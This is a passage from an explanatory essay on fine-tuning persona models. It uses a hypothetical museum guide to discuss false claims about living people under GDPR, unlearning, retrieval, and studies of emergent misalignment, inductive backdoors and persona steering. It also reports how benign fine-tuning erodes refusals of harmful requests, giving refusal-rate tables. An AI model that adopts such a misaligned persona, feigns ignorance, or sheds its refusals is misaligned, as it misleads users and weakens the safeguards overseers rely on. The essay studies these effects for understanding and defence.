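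A museum could face the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the guide liked to joke on her tours that Mrs Pargeter, who is still alive and gave the museum the clock in the hall, had stolen it from her sister. A reviewer approves the joke because it is funny and sounds exactly like the guide. The trained model then sometimes tells visitors as fact that the clock is stolen.

To find out whether this happens, the museum has to ask questions and read the answers. If a share $q$ of phrasings brings out the false claim, and a tester tries $n$ phrasings chosen at random, the chance of missing it every time is

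$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-q)^n$$

When $q$ is 1 per cent, a tester who asks 100 questions has a 37 per cent chance of missing the claim, and one who asks 300 has a 5 per cent chance. If one phrasing in a thousand brings out the claim, the tester needs about 3,000 questions to reduce that risk to 5 per cent. At that rate, a popular chatbot that answers 10,000 questions about the person would still repeat the claim about ten times.

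The formula also holds only if the tester asks what real users ask. Holmen's question followed others about his family, so a tester who opened a fresh conversation each time might never have seen the story. The work grows with the number of people. If the guide's tours mention forty living donors and neighbours, asking 300 questions about each produces 12,000 answers, and whoever checks them has to know the truth about all forty people.

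### Tracing, probing and comparing

Researchers can also trace a model's output back to the texts it learned from. The simplest way is to search the training data for matching strings of words. Liu and colleagues used such matches to detect copied books, but the method misses anything reworded, such as DigiDan's outdated book announcement.

A more ambitious method estimates how much each training text influenced an output, whether or not they share any words. For a training text $z$ and an output $y$, the estimate is

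$$I(z, y) = \nabla L(y)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

$\nabla L(z)$ is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss on the training text $z$ fastest, and $\nabla L(y)$ is the same for the output $y$. $H$ describes how the overall training loss curves around the current weights. If the formula gives a large positive value, giving $z$ slightly more weight in training would have made $y$ more likely. For a large model, $H$ is too big to compute, so researchers approximate it.

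In the museum's case, either method might find the joke. In Holmen's case, the most influential texts could be reports of crimes committed by other people, and removing them wouldn't be a remedy. Holmen couldn't have tried it anyway, because only OpenAI has the training data. Some effects also come from a whole set of texts, as in Ye and colleagues' experiment, so a list of influential texts may not explain much.

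Probes look for signs in a model's internal activity that it treats a statement as true. They would probably not expose a false claim about a private person. Slocum and colleagues' stricter probe missed invented events set after the model's training data ended, and such a claim is similar because nothing else in the weights contradicts it. Even a perfect probe would only show what the model treats as true, so checking whether Mrs Pargeter stole the clock would still mean asking someone who knows, such as her sister.

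Unlike Holmen, the museum can compare its model before and after fine-tuning. It can also read the probabilities directly instead of waiting for the claim to appear. Suppose that after the words "Mrs Pargeter's clock was", the probability of "stolen" is 0.01 in the original model and 0.30 in the fine-tuned one. The natural logarithm of the ratio is 3.4, a large shift for one word, and a reviewer would see it even if the model usually chose a different word.

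This catches rare errors with much less computation than sampling, but only for claims that the tester has thought of. Comparing the weights doesn't require guessing which claims to test, and it can reveal where someone made a rank-one edit. A persona adapter is harder to interpret because it combines the effects of hundreds of texts in every layer it touches. Comparison also can't show whether the original model was right, so it misses any slander that both models repeat.

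### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay (Article 5(1)(d)). It also gives people the right to see their data (Article 15), to have errors corrected (Article 16) and, on certain grounds, to have data erased (Article 17). The Irish Data Protection Commission defines personal data as information about a living person, so Mrs Pargeter has these rights and Dennett no longer does.

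Lawyers wrote these rules for records, and regulators have had to decide whether they apply to weights. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB said a trained model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of obtaining personal data about anyone in its training data, whether through deliberate extraction or by accident through an ordinary question. The board says personal data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters even when nobody designed the model to reveal it. It also recognises that data obtained from a model may be inaccurate, because the model inferred it statistically.

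Some models can't qualify as anonymous. The board's examples are a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person to mimic their voice, and any model designed to answer questions about a specific person using personal data from its training. The first example concerns the sound of a voice, not prose style, but a replica of a living philosopher that tells users what he thinks seems to fit the second.

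OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. In May 2024, a European Data Protection Board task force concluded that such measures help people avoid misreading the output but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024) reported. The task force also noted that OpenAI suggests erasure to users when correction is not technically feasible, according to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*.

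Erasure would be an odd substitute for correction in Holmen's case. The only personal data the model may have held about him, his home town and his sons, were true. Lomas suggests that a gap in the model's data could have led it to generate false details, and erasing the true data would widen that gap.

OpenAI could defend itself using Article 5(1)(d), which requires accuracy to be judged "having regard to the purposes" of the processing. It could argue that a language model's purpose is to produce plausible text, not to record facts. This argument seems weak for a product that people use to find out who someone is, especially now that it searches the web for answers. The Irish commission has yet to rule on any such argument in Holmen's case.

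The board's newer guidance, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), covers data that companies collect from the web for training and fine-tuning. The draft, published for consultation in July 2026, recommends reliable sources, a timestamp on the data and validation before training. *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*, a summary by the law firm REVERA, adds that the accuracy duty extends to personal data the trained model outputs. Timestamps help the person who reviews the corpus, but the date does not stay attached to a claim in the weights unless the training text includes it.

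### Blocking and retraining

The quickest remedy is an output filter, software that checks a model's answers and blocks those that contain, for example, a particular name. The EDPB lists output filters among the measures that can reduce risks to people. However, a filter doesn't change the weights, and it may miss the claim when a user describes Holmen without naming him. It can also block true statements, or answers about another person with the same name.

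noyb objects that the GDPR applies to data inside a company's systems as much as to data it shows to users. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary on the draft guidelines, raises a similar objection. The EDPB accepts, it says, that nobody can really delete personal data from a trained model at present, yet the board counts filters in a company's favour when it weighs the company's interests against people's rights. The commentary contrasts this with search engines, which can remove a result about a person on request, in a way that the person can check.

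In Holmen's case, the objection depends on what the weights contain. If they store a false statement learned in training, a filter only hides it. If the model instead made up the story while generating its answer, the weights may contain nothing about the crime to delete, and preventing the output is most of what anyone can do.

noyb's own request, to fine-tune the model so that it answers accurately about Holmen, has a cost for his privacy. To teach a model the truth about a private man, OpenAI would have to train it on texts about him, and the experiments on synthetic documents suggest that it would need many of them. It would then have stored far more about Holmen than before. Training the model to say that it doesn't know who he is would respect his privacy better. It would also have to do so for a question asked the other way round, such as one about fathers convicted of murder in Trondheim.

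noyb says that only retraining the entire model could make an individual absolutely sure that the output is gone. Retraining without the offending texts does remove what those texts taught, and the EDPB's opinion allows regulators to go as far as ordering a company to erase a model, if that is proportionate. But even a model retrained from nothing could invent another crime for Holmen, because the tendency to guess doesn't depend on any text about him. The complaint has also put his name beside the false story in news reports around the world. The reports say that the story is untrue, but a new model trained on them would meet the name and the crime together far more often than the old one did.

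The false claim is much easier to remove if the museum used LoRA. The original weights are unchanged, so deleting the adapter removes everything that fine-tuning added. The museum can then correct the text about the clock and train a new adapter. This only works if it has kept the corpus and can find every text that repeats the joke, which is a good reason to label each training text with its source, its date and the people it names.

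Reviewers can also keep personal data out of the training data. The EDPB suggests replacing real names with fake ones where the substance of the data doesn't matter. For example, "Mrs Pargeter stole it from her sister, my dears" keeps its humour with an invented donor, but the name shouldn't belong to someone else in the town. OpenAI now uses a filtering tool to mask details such as names and phone numbers in its training data, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*. The company has also retired earlier models that broke Canadian privacy law.

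### Unlearning, or hiding

Unlearning is an attempt to remove selected knowledge from a trained model without starting again. A basic version trains on two sets of texts at once, one to forget and one to keep:

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \mu L_{\text{keep}}$$

The minus sign reverses ordinary training, so each step makes the texts to be forgotten less likely. The second term, weighted by a constant $\mu$, is meant to protect everything else. Since the loss on the forgotten texts can rise without limit, the reversed term can damage the whole model if training runs too long.

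After unlearning, the model may no longer output the claim that Mrs Pargeter stole the clock. Unlearning may have removed the association from its weights, or only trained the model to suppress it. A tester who asks only about the clock can't tell which.

Evidence from other kinds of training suggests that suppression is common. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning brought back books that post-training had suppressed, and Dang and colleagues' model recovered old facts without being taught them again. In both cases, the model still had information it had stopped giving in its answers. Neither group tested deliberate unlearning, which might remove more of the information.

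A fairer test of unlearning would follow the same pattern. The tester would make the model forget the claim, fine-tune it on unrelated material, and then ask about the clock again. If the model mentioned the theft, the claim was still in its weights. People who build personas run part of this test by accident, because they fine-tune models already trained to withhold some information. A model that had learned not to reveal a stranger's address might start revealing it after training on a novelist's prose.

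### A record that someone can correct

With retrieval, the museum can keep the clock's history in a store outside the model. The entry might list Mrs Pargeter as the donor in 1998, the museum's register as the source, and last March as the date a member of staff checked it. If she complains about an error, the museum can show her the entry, correct it and give visitors the right answer the same afternoon. She can check the correction by reading the new entry instead of asking the model 300 questions.

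Deleting an entry is still difficult. In February 2026 the EDPB (2026) announced that a review of how organisations handle deletion requests had identified challenges to the full implementation of the right to erasure. Zero Day Diary's *EDPB says right to erasure is still being undermined by weak controller* (2026) lists weak procedures, inconsistent deletion and difficulties with backups among them. The museum would have to remove the old entry from its backups and search index as well as from the store. It should also avoid training later models on its visitors' conversations, because that would carry the retrieved facts into the weights. noyb points out that ChatGPT feeds users' conversations back into training by default.

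The software can also find the wrong passage. A search for Mrs Pargeter might return an entry about her mother-in-law, and a web search for a private person might return pages about a stranger with the same name.

Sometimes the model has the right passage but does not use it properly. Shenfeld and colleagues always supplied the right article, but their model still got some details wrong. The *Panza* models had to learn in training when to ignore a retrieved email, but such training can also make a model ignore a passage it needs.

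The hardest case is when the retrieved passage conflicts with the weights. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, claims learned from many documents held up better when challenged than claims in the prompt. If the guide's corpus thoroughly teaches the model that the museum shuts at five, that training will work against a retrieved passage that gives the time as six, and a visitor who insists on five may lead the model to answer five.

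### Testing a voice with its facts kept elsewhere

Many developers therefore use fine-tuning for the voice and retrieval for the facts, as *Panza* did for emails. The results of the Individual Turing Test also support this division.

Fine-tuning always puts some facts into the weights along with the voice, and these can appear in answers when retrieval fails or the model ignores the retrieved passage. Suppose, for illustration, that the software finds the right passage for 95 questions in 100 and the model follows it 97 per cent of the time. About 92 answers will then be based on the store, and the other eight will come from the weights. If the training corpus contained the old closing time, most of those eight will be wrong and will sound just like the guide. If it left out closing times and included answers such as "I'd have to look that up, my dears", many of the eight will be harmless.

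The museum can find out which of these it has by changing the store without changing the model. It could enter a closing time that nobody would guess, such as 6.10, and ask the question in 300 ways. Any answer of "five" must then come from somewhere other than the store. It could also delete the entry and check whether the model answers "I don't know", supply another museum's entry and check whether the answer points out the mistake, or have a tester insist that the old time is correct.

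The same tests should include the people in the guide's stories. When the store has no entry about Mrs Pargeter, the model's output should not include any account of how she got her clock. If it still mentions a theft, the claim is in the weights, and the museum should correct the corpus and train the adapter again.

The voice needs a separate check, because a model that draws on database entries may start to imitate their style. An editor could take answers written with and without retrieved passages and replace every time, name and date with a blank. Judges would then compare the two sets. If they can still recognise the guide in both, the model has kept its voice when using retrieval.

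## Training on old bird names and its effect on the whole persona

The museum can test its model for the old closing time and the story about Mrs Pargeter's clock because it knows both were in the corpus. Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers on subjects the corpus never mentions.

In December 2025 Betley, Cocola and colleagues described several such cases in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with LoRA, making three passes through 208 examples in which the user asks for a bird species and the assistant gives a nineteenth-century name that people no longer use. The model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were living in the nineteenth century. It gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889, and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

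A parallel experiment used the former German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia, such as Breslau for Wrocław. After training on these names, the model behaved as if it were in Germany at some time between the 1920s and the 1940s. Similarly, a model trained to name only Israeli dishes when asked about food gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Betley and colleagues also showed that training on individually harmless facts can give a model a harmful persona.

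Betley's group repeated some of the experiments on open models, so the results are not unique to GPT-4.1. But they may not appear in every training run. When Ye and colleagues trained again on some of their own training sets, the side effects did not reappear, and they note that Betley's group had seen something similar.

Most tests would count an answer of 38 states as factual forgetting, since the original model could surely give the right number. But the interference that Kaplan and colleagues measured is an unlikely explanation, because training on a new name for a wren should mostly disturb the model's recall of facts about other birds. More likely, the model still has the number 50 in its weights and now answers as a speaker from another time would.

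That speaker's details don't all fit one date, since the telegraph was already more than thirty years old by the time the US had 38 states. Betley and colleagues describe the persona as a loose set of characters and behaviours that share only the century.

### What a reviewer would have seen

A reviewer who checked the bird examples one at a time would have found real birds, polite answers and nothing unsafe. An ornithologist might have marked the names as out of date, but would have had no reason to expect the fine-tuned model to give a wrong answer about the United States.

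A birdwatcher who likes old field guides could use one old name, but it would be very strange for anyone alive today to use two hundred in a row without a single modern one. This pattern is visible only across many lines.

A persona corpus is full of similar clues. Suppose the museum's guide calls the radio "the wireless" and gives directions by a cinema that closed in 1974. Her editor would keep these lines because they sound like her. But together they suggest a speaker from about 1960, and a model trained on them might answer as if it were still 1960 when a visitor asks whether the tearoom takes cards. The guide's answers cover far more subjects than 208 bird names do, and the modern details among them should weaken this effect. The letters of a novelist who died in 1890 have no modern details to weaken it.

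### Why the change spread beyond birds

The model could have fitted the training data equally well by learning only to use old names for birds. Betley and colleagues explain the broader result with an argument from probability, which they present as post hoc.

Let $N$ be a nineteenth-century persona, $B$ a modern persona that uses old names only for birds, and $D$ the training data. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after training:

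$$\frac{P(N \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid N)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(N)}{P(B)}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that $N$ and $B$ would each give an old name with probability 0.1, and GPT-4.1's usual persona with probability 0.001. Each example then favours $N$ and $B$ over the usual persona by a factor of 100. After ten examples the factor is $10^{20}$, enough to overcome almost any initial advantage of the usual persona.

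The data do not, however, change the odds between $N$ and $B$. Both predict the old names equally well, so the first ratio on the right is 1 no matter how many birds the set contains. GPT-4.1 was trained on a great many texts by nineteenth-century speakers and presumably none by people who are Victorian only about birds. If that makes $N$ a thousand times as probable as $B$ before fine-tuning, the ratio is still a thousand to one afterward.

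Fine-tuning approximates this calculation only roughly at best. Betley and colleagues add that a short LoRA run probably changes the model's existing representations little, which would also favour a familiar persona over a new one. They cite related work on bad medical advice, in which a model needed larger weight changes to learn the narrow behaviour than to learn the broad one.

By the same arithmetic, adding an example where the assistant gives the number of states as 50 could remedy this. If $B$ would answer this way with probability 0.9 and $N$ with probability 0.0001, the example shifts the odds by a factor of 9,000, so that they favour $B$ by nine to one. Real training would need more than one such example. Adding them might also only hide the problem, because Betley and colleagues found in another experiment that a model trained on a mixture can keep the unwanted persona for prompts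 that resemble the unusual examples.

### The persona selection account

In February 2026, Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah set out a general version of this idea in Anthropic's *The persona selection model*. They propose that a model learns in pre-training to simulate a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which users mostly deal with. On this view, a developer can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, because training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

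Much of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. Betley and other colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave such answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

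When the researchers presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. This fits the persona account well, because someone who slips flaws into a customer's program is probably careless or malicious, but writing flawed code for a security class is doing what the class requires.

Other evidence is more direct. Researchers trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. Another group found a pattern of activity inside an emergently misaligned model that also appears when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters.

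Some model behaviour doesn't resemble that of any character. Models have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 while solving much harder problems. Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the limits of the underlying model, which may be failing to portray a competent assistant. This explanation is reasonable for arithmetic, but almost any strange answer could be a bad portrayal, so the account is hard to refute.

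They leave open how complete the account is, including whether the model has goals of its own outside any character it portrays. One of their experiments is relevant to this second question but does not settle it. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin toss, in which heads would lead to a task that Claude likes and tails to a harmful one. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's. Across many versions of the test, the pre-trained model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

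By this reasoning, training a model to answer "I don't know" when it does know should make its persona more willing to lie. Marks and colleagues prefer an honest refusal such as "I can't say". The museum guide's "Let me look up today's hours for you, my dears" is therefore a good training answer only if the software actually looks them up.

### Measuring a persona inside the model

If fine-tuning changes which character a model portrays, researchers may be able to see the change in its internal activity. One tool for this is a persona vector, a direction in that activity associated with one trait. Lambert describes how to find it. Researchers have the model write answers that show a trait, such as sycophancy, and answers that don't. They record the activity at each layer, average it over each group, and subtract:

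$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}$$

Researchers keep the vector $v$ from the layer where adding it changes the model's behaviour most. They can measure how far a fine-tuned model's activity has moved along $v$, or weaken the trait by subtracting $v$ while the model writes.

Preventative steering instead adds the vector $v$ to the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, then stops adding it once training ends. Because the model already leans towards the trait during training, the loss puts less pressure on the weights to learn it. *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) applied this to training on new facts, which might otherwise also teach a model a habit of making things up.

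In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three models trained on sycophantic or hallucinated answers. Without steering, the trained models showed the trait at rates of 89 to 100 per cent. With the strongest steering, sycophancy fell to between 28 and 76 per cent, depending on the model, but hallucination fell only to between 70 and 95 per cent. General knowledge barely changed.

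Steering against hallucination had a much larger effect on how often Qwen 2.5 7B answered harmful requests, which fell from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent on one set. That unintended effect was welcome, but with the sycophancy vector, Llama's rate rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run. A direction that researchers label with one trait evidently contains parts of others, so using it to protect a persona can change the persona in new ways.

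Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured something broader in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the activity for each role and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to helpful professionals, with the default Assistant near the professional end. The researchers defined the axis as the Assistant's average activity minus the average over the roles.

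Nearly the same main directions appeared in the pre-trained version of Gemma 2 27B, so post-training had not created them. During long conversations, models drifted away from the Assistant when users were in emotional distress or pressed them to reflect on their own nature, and stayed close to it when users wanted help with code. Lu and colleagues reduced harmful answers by limiting how far a model's activity could move along the axis while it was running, without changing its weights.

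A museum could use the axis to measure how far training has moved its model, but an affectionate, slightly theatrical guide should lie some distance from the default Assistant, and a strict limit on that distance might remove her voice. A persona vector for "living in 1960" would be a better warning sign, but somebody would have to think of making one. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models, does not settle whether such a map of traits remains valid after fine-tuning.

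### Were the bad characters there already?

Nadaf looked for a harmful persona in Qwen 2.5 14B before any harmful training. He gave the model the same answer to read twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once with the same speaker described as careful. Since the answer was identical, the difference in the model's activity reflected only who was supposed to be speaking. He did this for four subjects, including code and sport, and the directions of these differences overlapped by 0.51, where chance would give less than 0.001.

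Removing these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing random directions had no such effect. Adding the directions to the original model, without any training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. Attempts to repair a model after training by editing its weights failed.

Nadaf measured an overlap of only 0.18 between the directions for recklessness and those for style, such as formal or casual wording. In this model, then, how a speaker talks is largely separate from how responsibly the speaker behaves. Removing the reckless directions also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach. A voice might survive this removal better because the overlap is small, but Nadaf did not train one.

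Not all of his results support the persona account. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time when he fine-tuned it on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time when he fine-tuned it on the same code presented as teaching material. The contrast that made the original discovery so persuasive was missing, or even reversed, in this smaller model.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of an evil persona. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close 822 test prompts were to the harmful training data, then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be (the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73). A model that was only told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern.

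This is good evidence against a complete switch of character, but weaker evidence against a partial one, in which the new character appears more often when a prompt resembles the training data. The bird-name results are also hard to explain by similarity to the training data alone, since a question about the number of states seems very unlike a request for a bird, though nobody has yet measured how similar the two are.

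Li and colleagues found that changing the format of the data while keeping its content, for example by turning medical advice into code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5 per cent on average.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found another effect of form. They trained four open models on subtly harmful advice, which made 17 to 35 per cent of their answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Good advice on the same subjects had almost no such effect. They then searched a million web pages for text that activated the same internal features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these human-written pages did not reliably make the models misaligned, but training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had made from the same content did.

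The persona account can explain this result, because an answer given as the Assistant is evidence about the Assistant, whereas a story about a villain is evidence only that such stories exist. But the pairs differed from the web pages in both wording and form, and Vetter and colleagues can't tell which difference mattered.

That gap matters to people who build personas. The DigiDan team trained on Dennett's prose with blank prompts, which resembles training on the web pages. The museum turns its guide's words into answers, so its corpus combines the question-and-answer form of the pairs with a person's wording. If the form causes the gap, turning a writer's work into questions and answers makes the model more likely to adopt the whole character, including unwanted parts.

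Some of these effects may be less robust than they look. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers matched the lengths, the quick correction largely disappeared, and the models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

### How far a trained trait spreads

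Developers often train a persona with a fixed instruction at the start of every prompt, such as "You are the museum's guide". In October 2026 Zhao, Wu and colleagues, in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, examined when a behaviour stays with its instruction. OpenAI had run into this problem after rewarding metaphors about creatures in a nerdy persona, when goblins began to turn up in other conversations. Zhao and colleagues trained models to mention goblins, among other behaviours, and measured how narrowly each one spread:

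$$\Delta = B_{\text{training context}} - \text{average of } B_{\text{other contexts}}$$

$B$ is how often the behaviour appears. Suppose the guide's model uses "my dears" in 90 per cent of answers under its own instruction, and in 85 and 75 per cent under two others. The average of the other two is 80 per cent, so $\Delta$ is only 10 points and the habit has spread widely. If the other two rates were 15 and 5 per cent, $\Delta$ would be 80 points.

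Across 120 fine-tuned models, the trained behaviour spread less when the training instruction put the model in a state far from its default persona. The correlation between this distance and $\Delta$ was 0.72 for Qwen3 4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. The goblin behaviour spread widely after training under "You are a helpful assistant", because that training changed the persona that all the others share. Earlier fine-tuning without an instruction also made later habits spread further.

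A distinctive instruction would therefore help a museum that uses one model for both its guide and its accounts. It would help visitors less, because they always talk to the guide. If the guide's corpus has taught the model that it is 1960, visitors will still encounter that belief even when it is confined to the guide persona.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked how far a trait spreads from one subject to another. They trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject and measured the same trait on others. Across different models and training settings, the two rates fell close to a line:

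$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly the trait grows on the other subject as the model learns it on the trained one.

Smaller LoRA ranks and other common ways of restraining training hardly changed the slope, and they reduced the spread mainly by teaching the trait less well. The choice of which layers to train had a larger effect on the slope. For unsafe medical advice spreading to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. With an invented $\alpha$ of −0.5 in both cases, a model that gives unsafe answers to 90 per cent of medical questions would give them to 62 per cent of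 repair questions with the steeper slope and 49 per cent with the shallower one.

Sycophancy, by contrast, was about as common on new subjects as on the trained one, whichever layers the researchers changed. This fits the Oxford team's finding that warm models tended to agree with users on both medicine and trivia. If a guide's affectionate manner includes agreeing with people, training only the last layers probably won't confine that habit to the trained subject.

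The line also predicts less well for a new model than for the models used to draw it. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one model out and predicted its results from the others, the line explained a median of 94 per cent of the variation for sycophancy but 67 per cent for unsafe answers. Researchers must also choose a trait and measure it on both subjects before they can draw the line. The method could therefore estimate how far a known habit will spread, but it could not have revealed that training on bird names would change the model's answer about the number of states.

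### Reviewing the corpus as a whole

Before training, a reviewer could take a large sample of the museum's corpus and ask who would write all of it, when, where and with what opinions. She could also ask a language model the same question, since a frontier model forecast side effects better than the experts in Ye and colleagues' study. The experts were right more often when they felt more confident.

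If the answer is "someone in 1960", she can still keep the word "wireless". She could add answers in the guide's voice about phones, card payments and this year's exhibitions. She could also rewrite some prompts to give a reason for the old-fashioned wording, for example by asking how the guide's mother would have described the radio. The old word is then evidence that the guide is answering the question, and only weak evidence of what year it is. Marks and colleagues call this kind of rewriting inoculation prompting. Betley and colleagues expect it to help against misalignment from data like theirs, but only if the developer already knows which change to guard against.

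After training, the museum needs a comparison. It could replace the dated words in a copy of the corpus with modern ones, train another adapter on the copy, and ask both models and the original model the same questions. If only the model trained on the dated words answers as if the country still uses shillings, the wording is the likely cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses matched controls of this kind and scores eight behaviours separately, because two models with the same overall rate of bad answers can give very different kinds of bad answers.

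Testing requires several wordings of each question and several training runs on each corpus. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of their test questions without changing their meaning, the average harmfulness of the answers to a single question varied by 50 to 75 points out of 100.

The hardest part is choosing which questions to ask the model. Anyone who has heard about the bird names will ask what year it is, but few people would think to ask about politics if the model had been trained on recipes.

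## Ninety-five role-play characters and the loss of refusals

A model's refusal rate is the share of dangerous requests it declines. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this rate before and after fine-tuning a model to play 95 characters, including Po from *Kung Fu Panda* and the physicist Stephen Hawking.

Each character had its own fine-tuned copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the average refusal rate fell from 98.46 to 74.78 per cent, while the average role-play score rose from 19.62 to 27.32. The fall in refusals is far too large to be chance, since the standard error on 520 requests is about 2 points even for a single model.

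The researchers then trained two more models on ten of the characters and used three sets of harmful requests. The table gives the average refusal rates.

| Model | Before | All weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 83.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 85.7% |

Compared with training all the weights, LoRA halved the loss of refusals on Llama but nearly doubled it on Gemma, so a small adapter does not reliably preserve refusals.

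Models trained to play villains lost the most refusals. After training, the model playing Freddy Krueger, the murderer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 23.5 per cent of harmful requests, and the one playing Gaston, the vain hunter in Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7 per cent. The models playing Hawking and Queen Catherine, a shrewd but compassionate ruler, refused 88.9 and 94.0 per cent respectively.

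The role-play score is a poor measure of voice. It counts the words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. Half of the score uses plain reference answers to general questions, and the other half tests what the model knows about the character. The benchmark also has a score for speaking style, but Zhao and colleagues left it out. The study therefore measured the loss of refusals much better than it measured any gain in voice.

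### Harmless data without a character

Refusals can also disappear when the training data contain no character. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular collections of harmless instructions, such as Alpaca and Dolly. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the answers for harm. Both models became more harmful, though less so than after training on deliberately harmful examples. Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning might undo the models' safety training, or that training for helpfulness might work against training for harmlessness.

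The effect persisted in later models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two 2024 models on Alpaca and tested them with Qi's set of requests. The table gives the share of requests that received a harmful answer.

| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
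| Qwen 2.5 7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

The first column of results after training is alarming for anyone who trains all the weights on a small persona corpus, which has about a hundred examples too. But the training was harsh, with five passes through the examples at five times the learning rate that Zhao and colleagues used for their single pass. It also lowered Llama's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent, so it damaged more than the model's refusals.

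LoRA also protects the model less as the training data grow. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 Alpaca examples using a small LoRA adapter. Harmful answers rose from 11.0 to 61.8 per cent on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 requests of the kinds that fine-tuned models are most likely to answer. With 1,000 randomly chosen examples, the figure was 26.3 per cent.

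The original finding has therefore held up on newer small models, although the size of the loss depends heavily on the model, the training settings and the test questions. Apart from Qi's work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose size OpenAI has not published, none of these studies trained a model with more than ten billion weights. They provide little evidence about how easily today's leading models would lose their refusals.

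### What changes inside the model

A model might answer a dangerous request because it no longer detects the danger, or because it detects the danger and answers anyway. Zhang and colleagues tried to tell these two causes apart by finding two directions in Llama 3's internal activity. One separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the other separates answers that comply from answers that refuse. In the middle layers, the two directions were nearly unrelated.

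After harmless fine-tuning, the model's activity on harmful requests had barely moved along the first direction but had moved much further towards compliance. Harmful and harmless prompts also remained clearly separate in its activity, so the model could still tell them apart but had become more inclined to comply.

Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They measured how strongly the probability of a refusal reacts to small changes in the weights, using an estimate of the Fisher information:

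$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, g_i^{\top}, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

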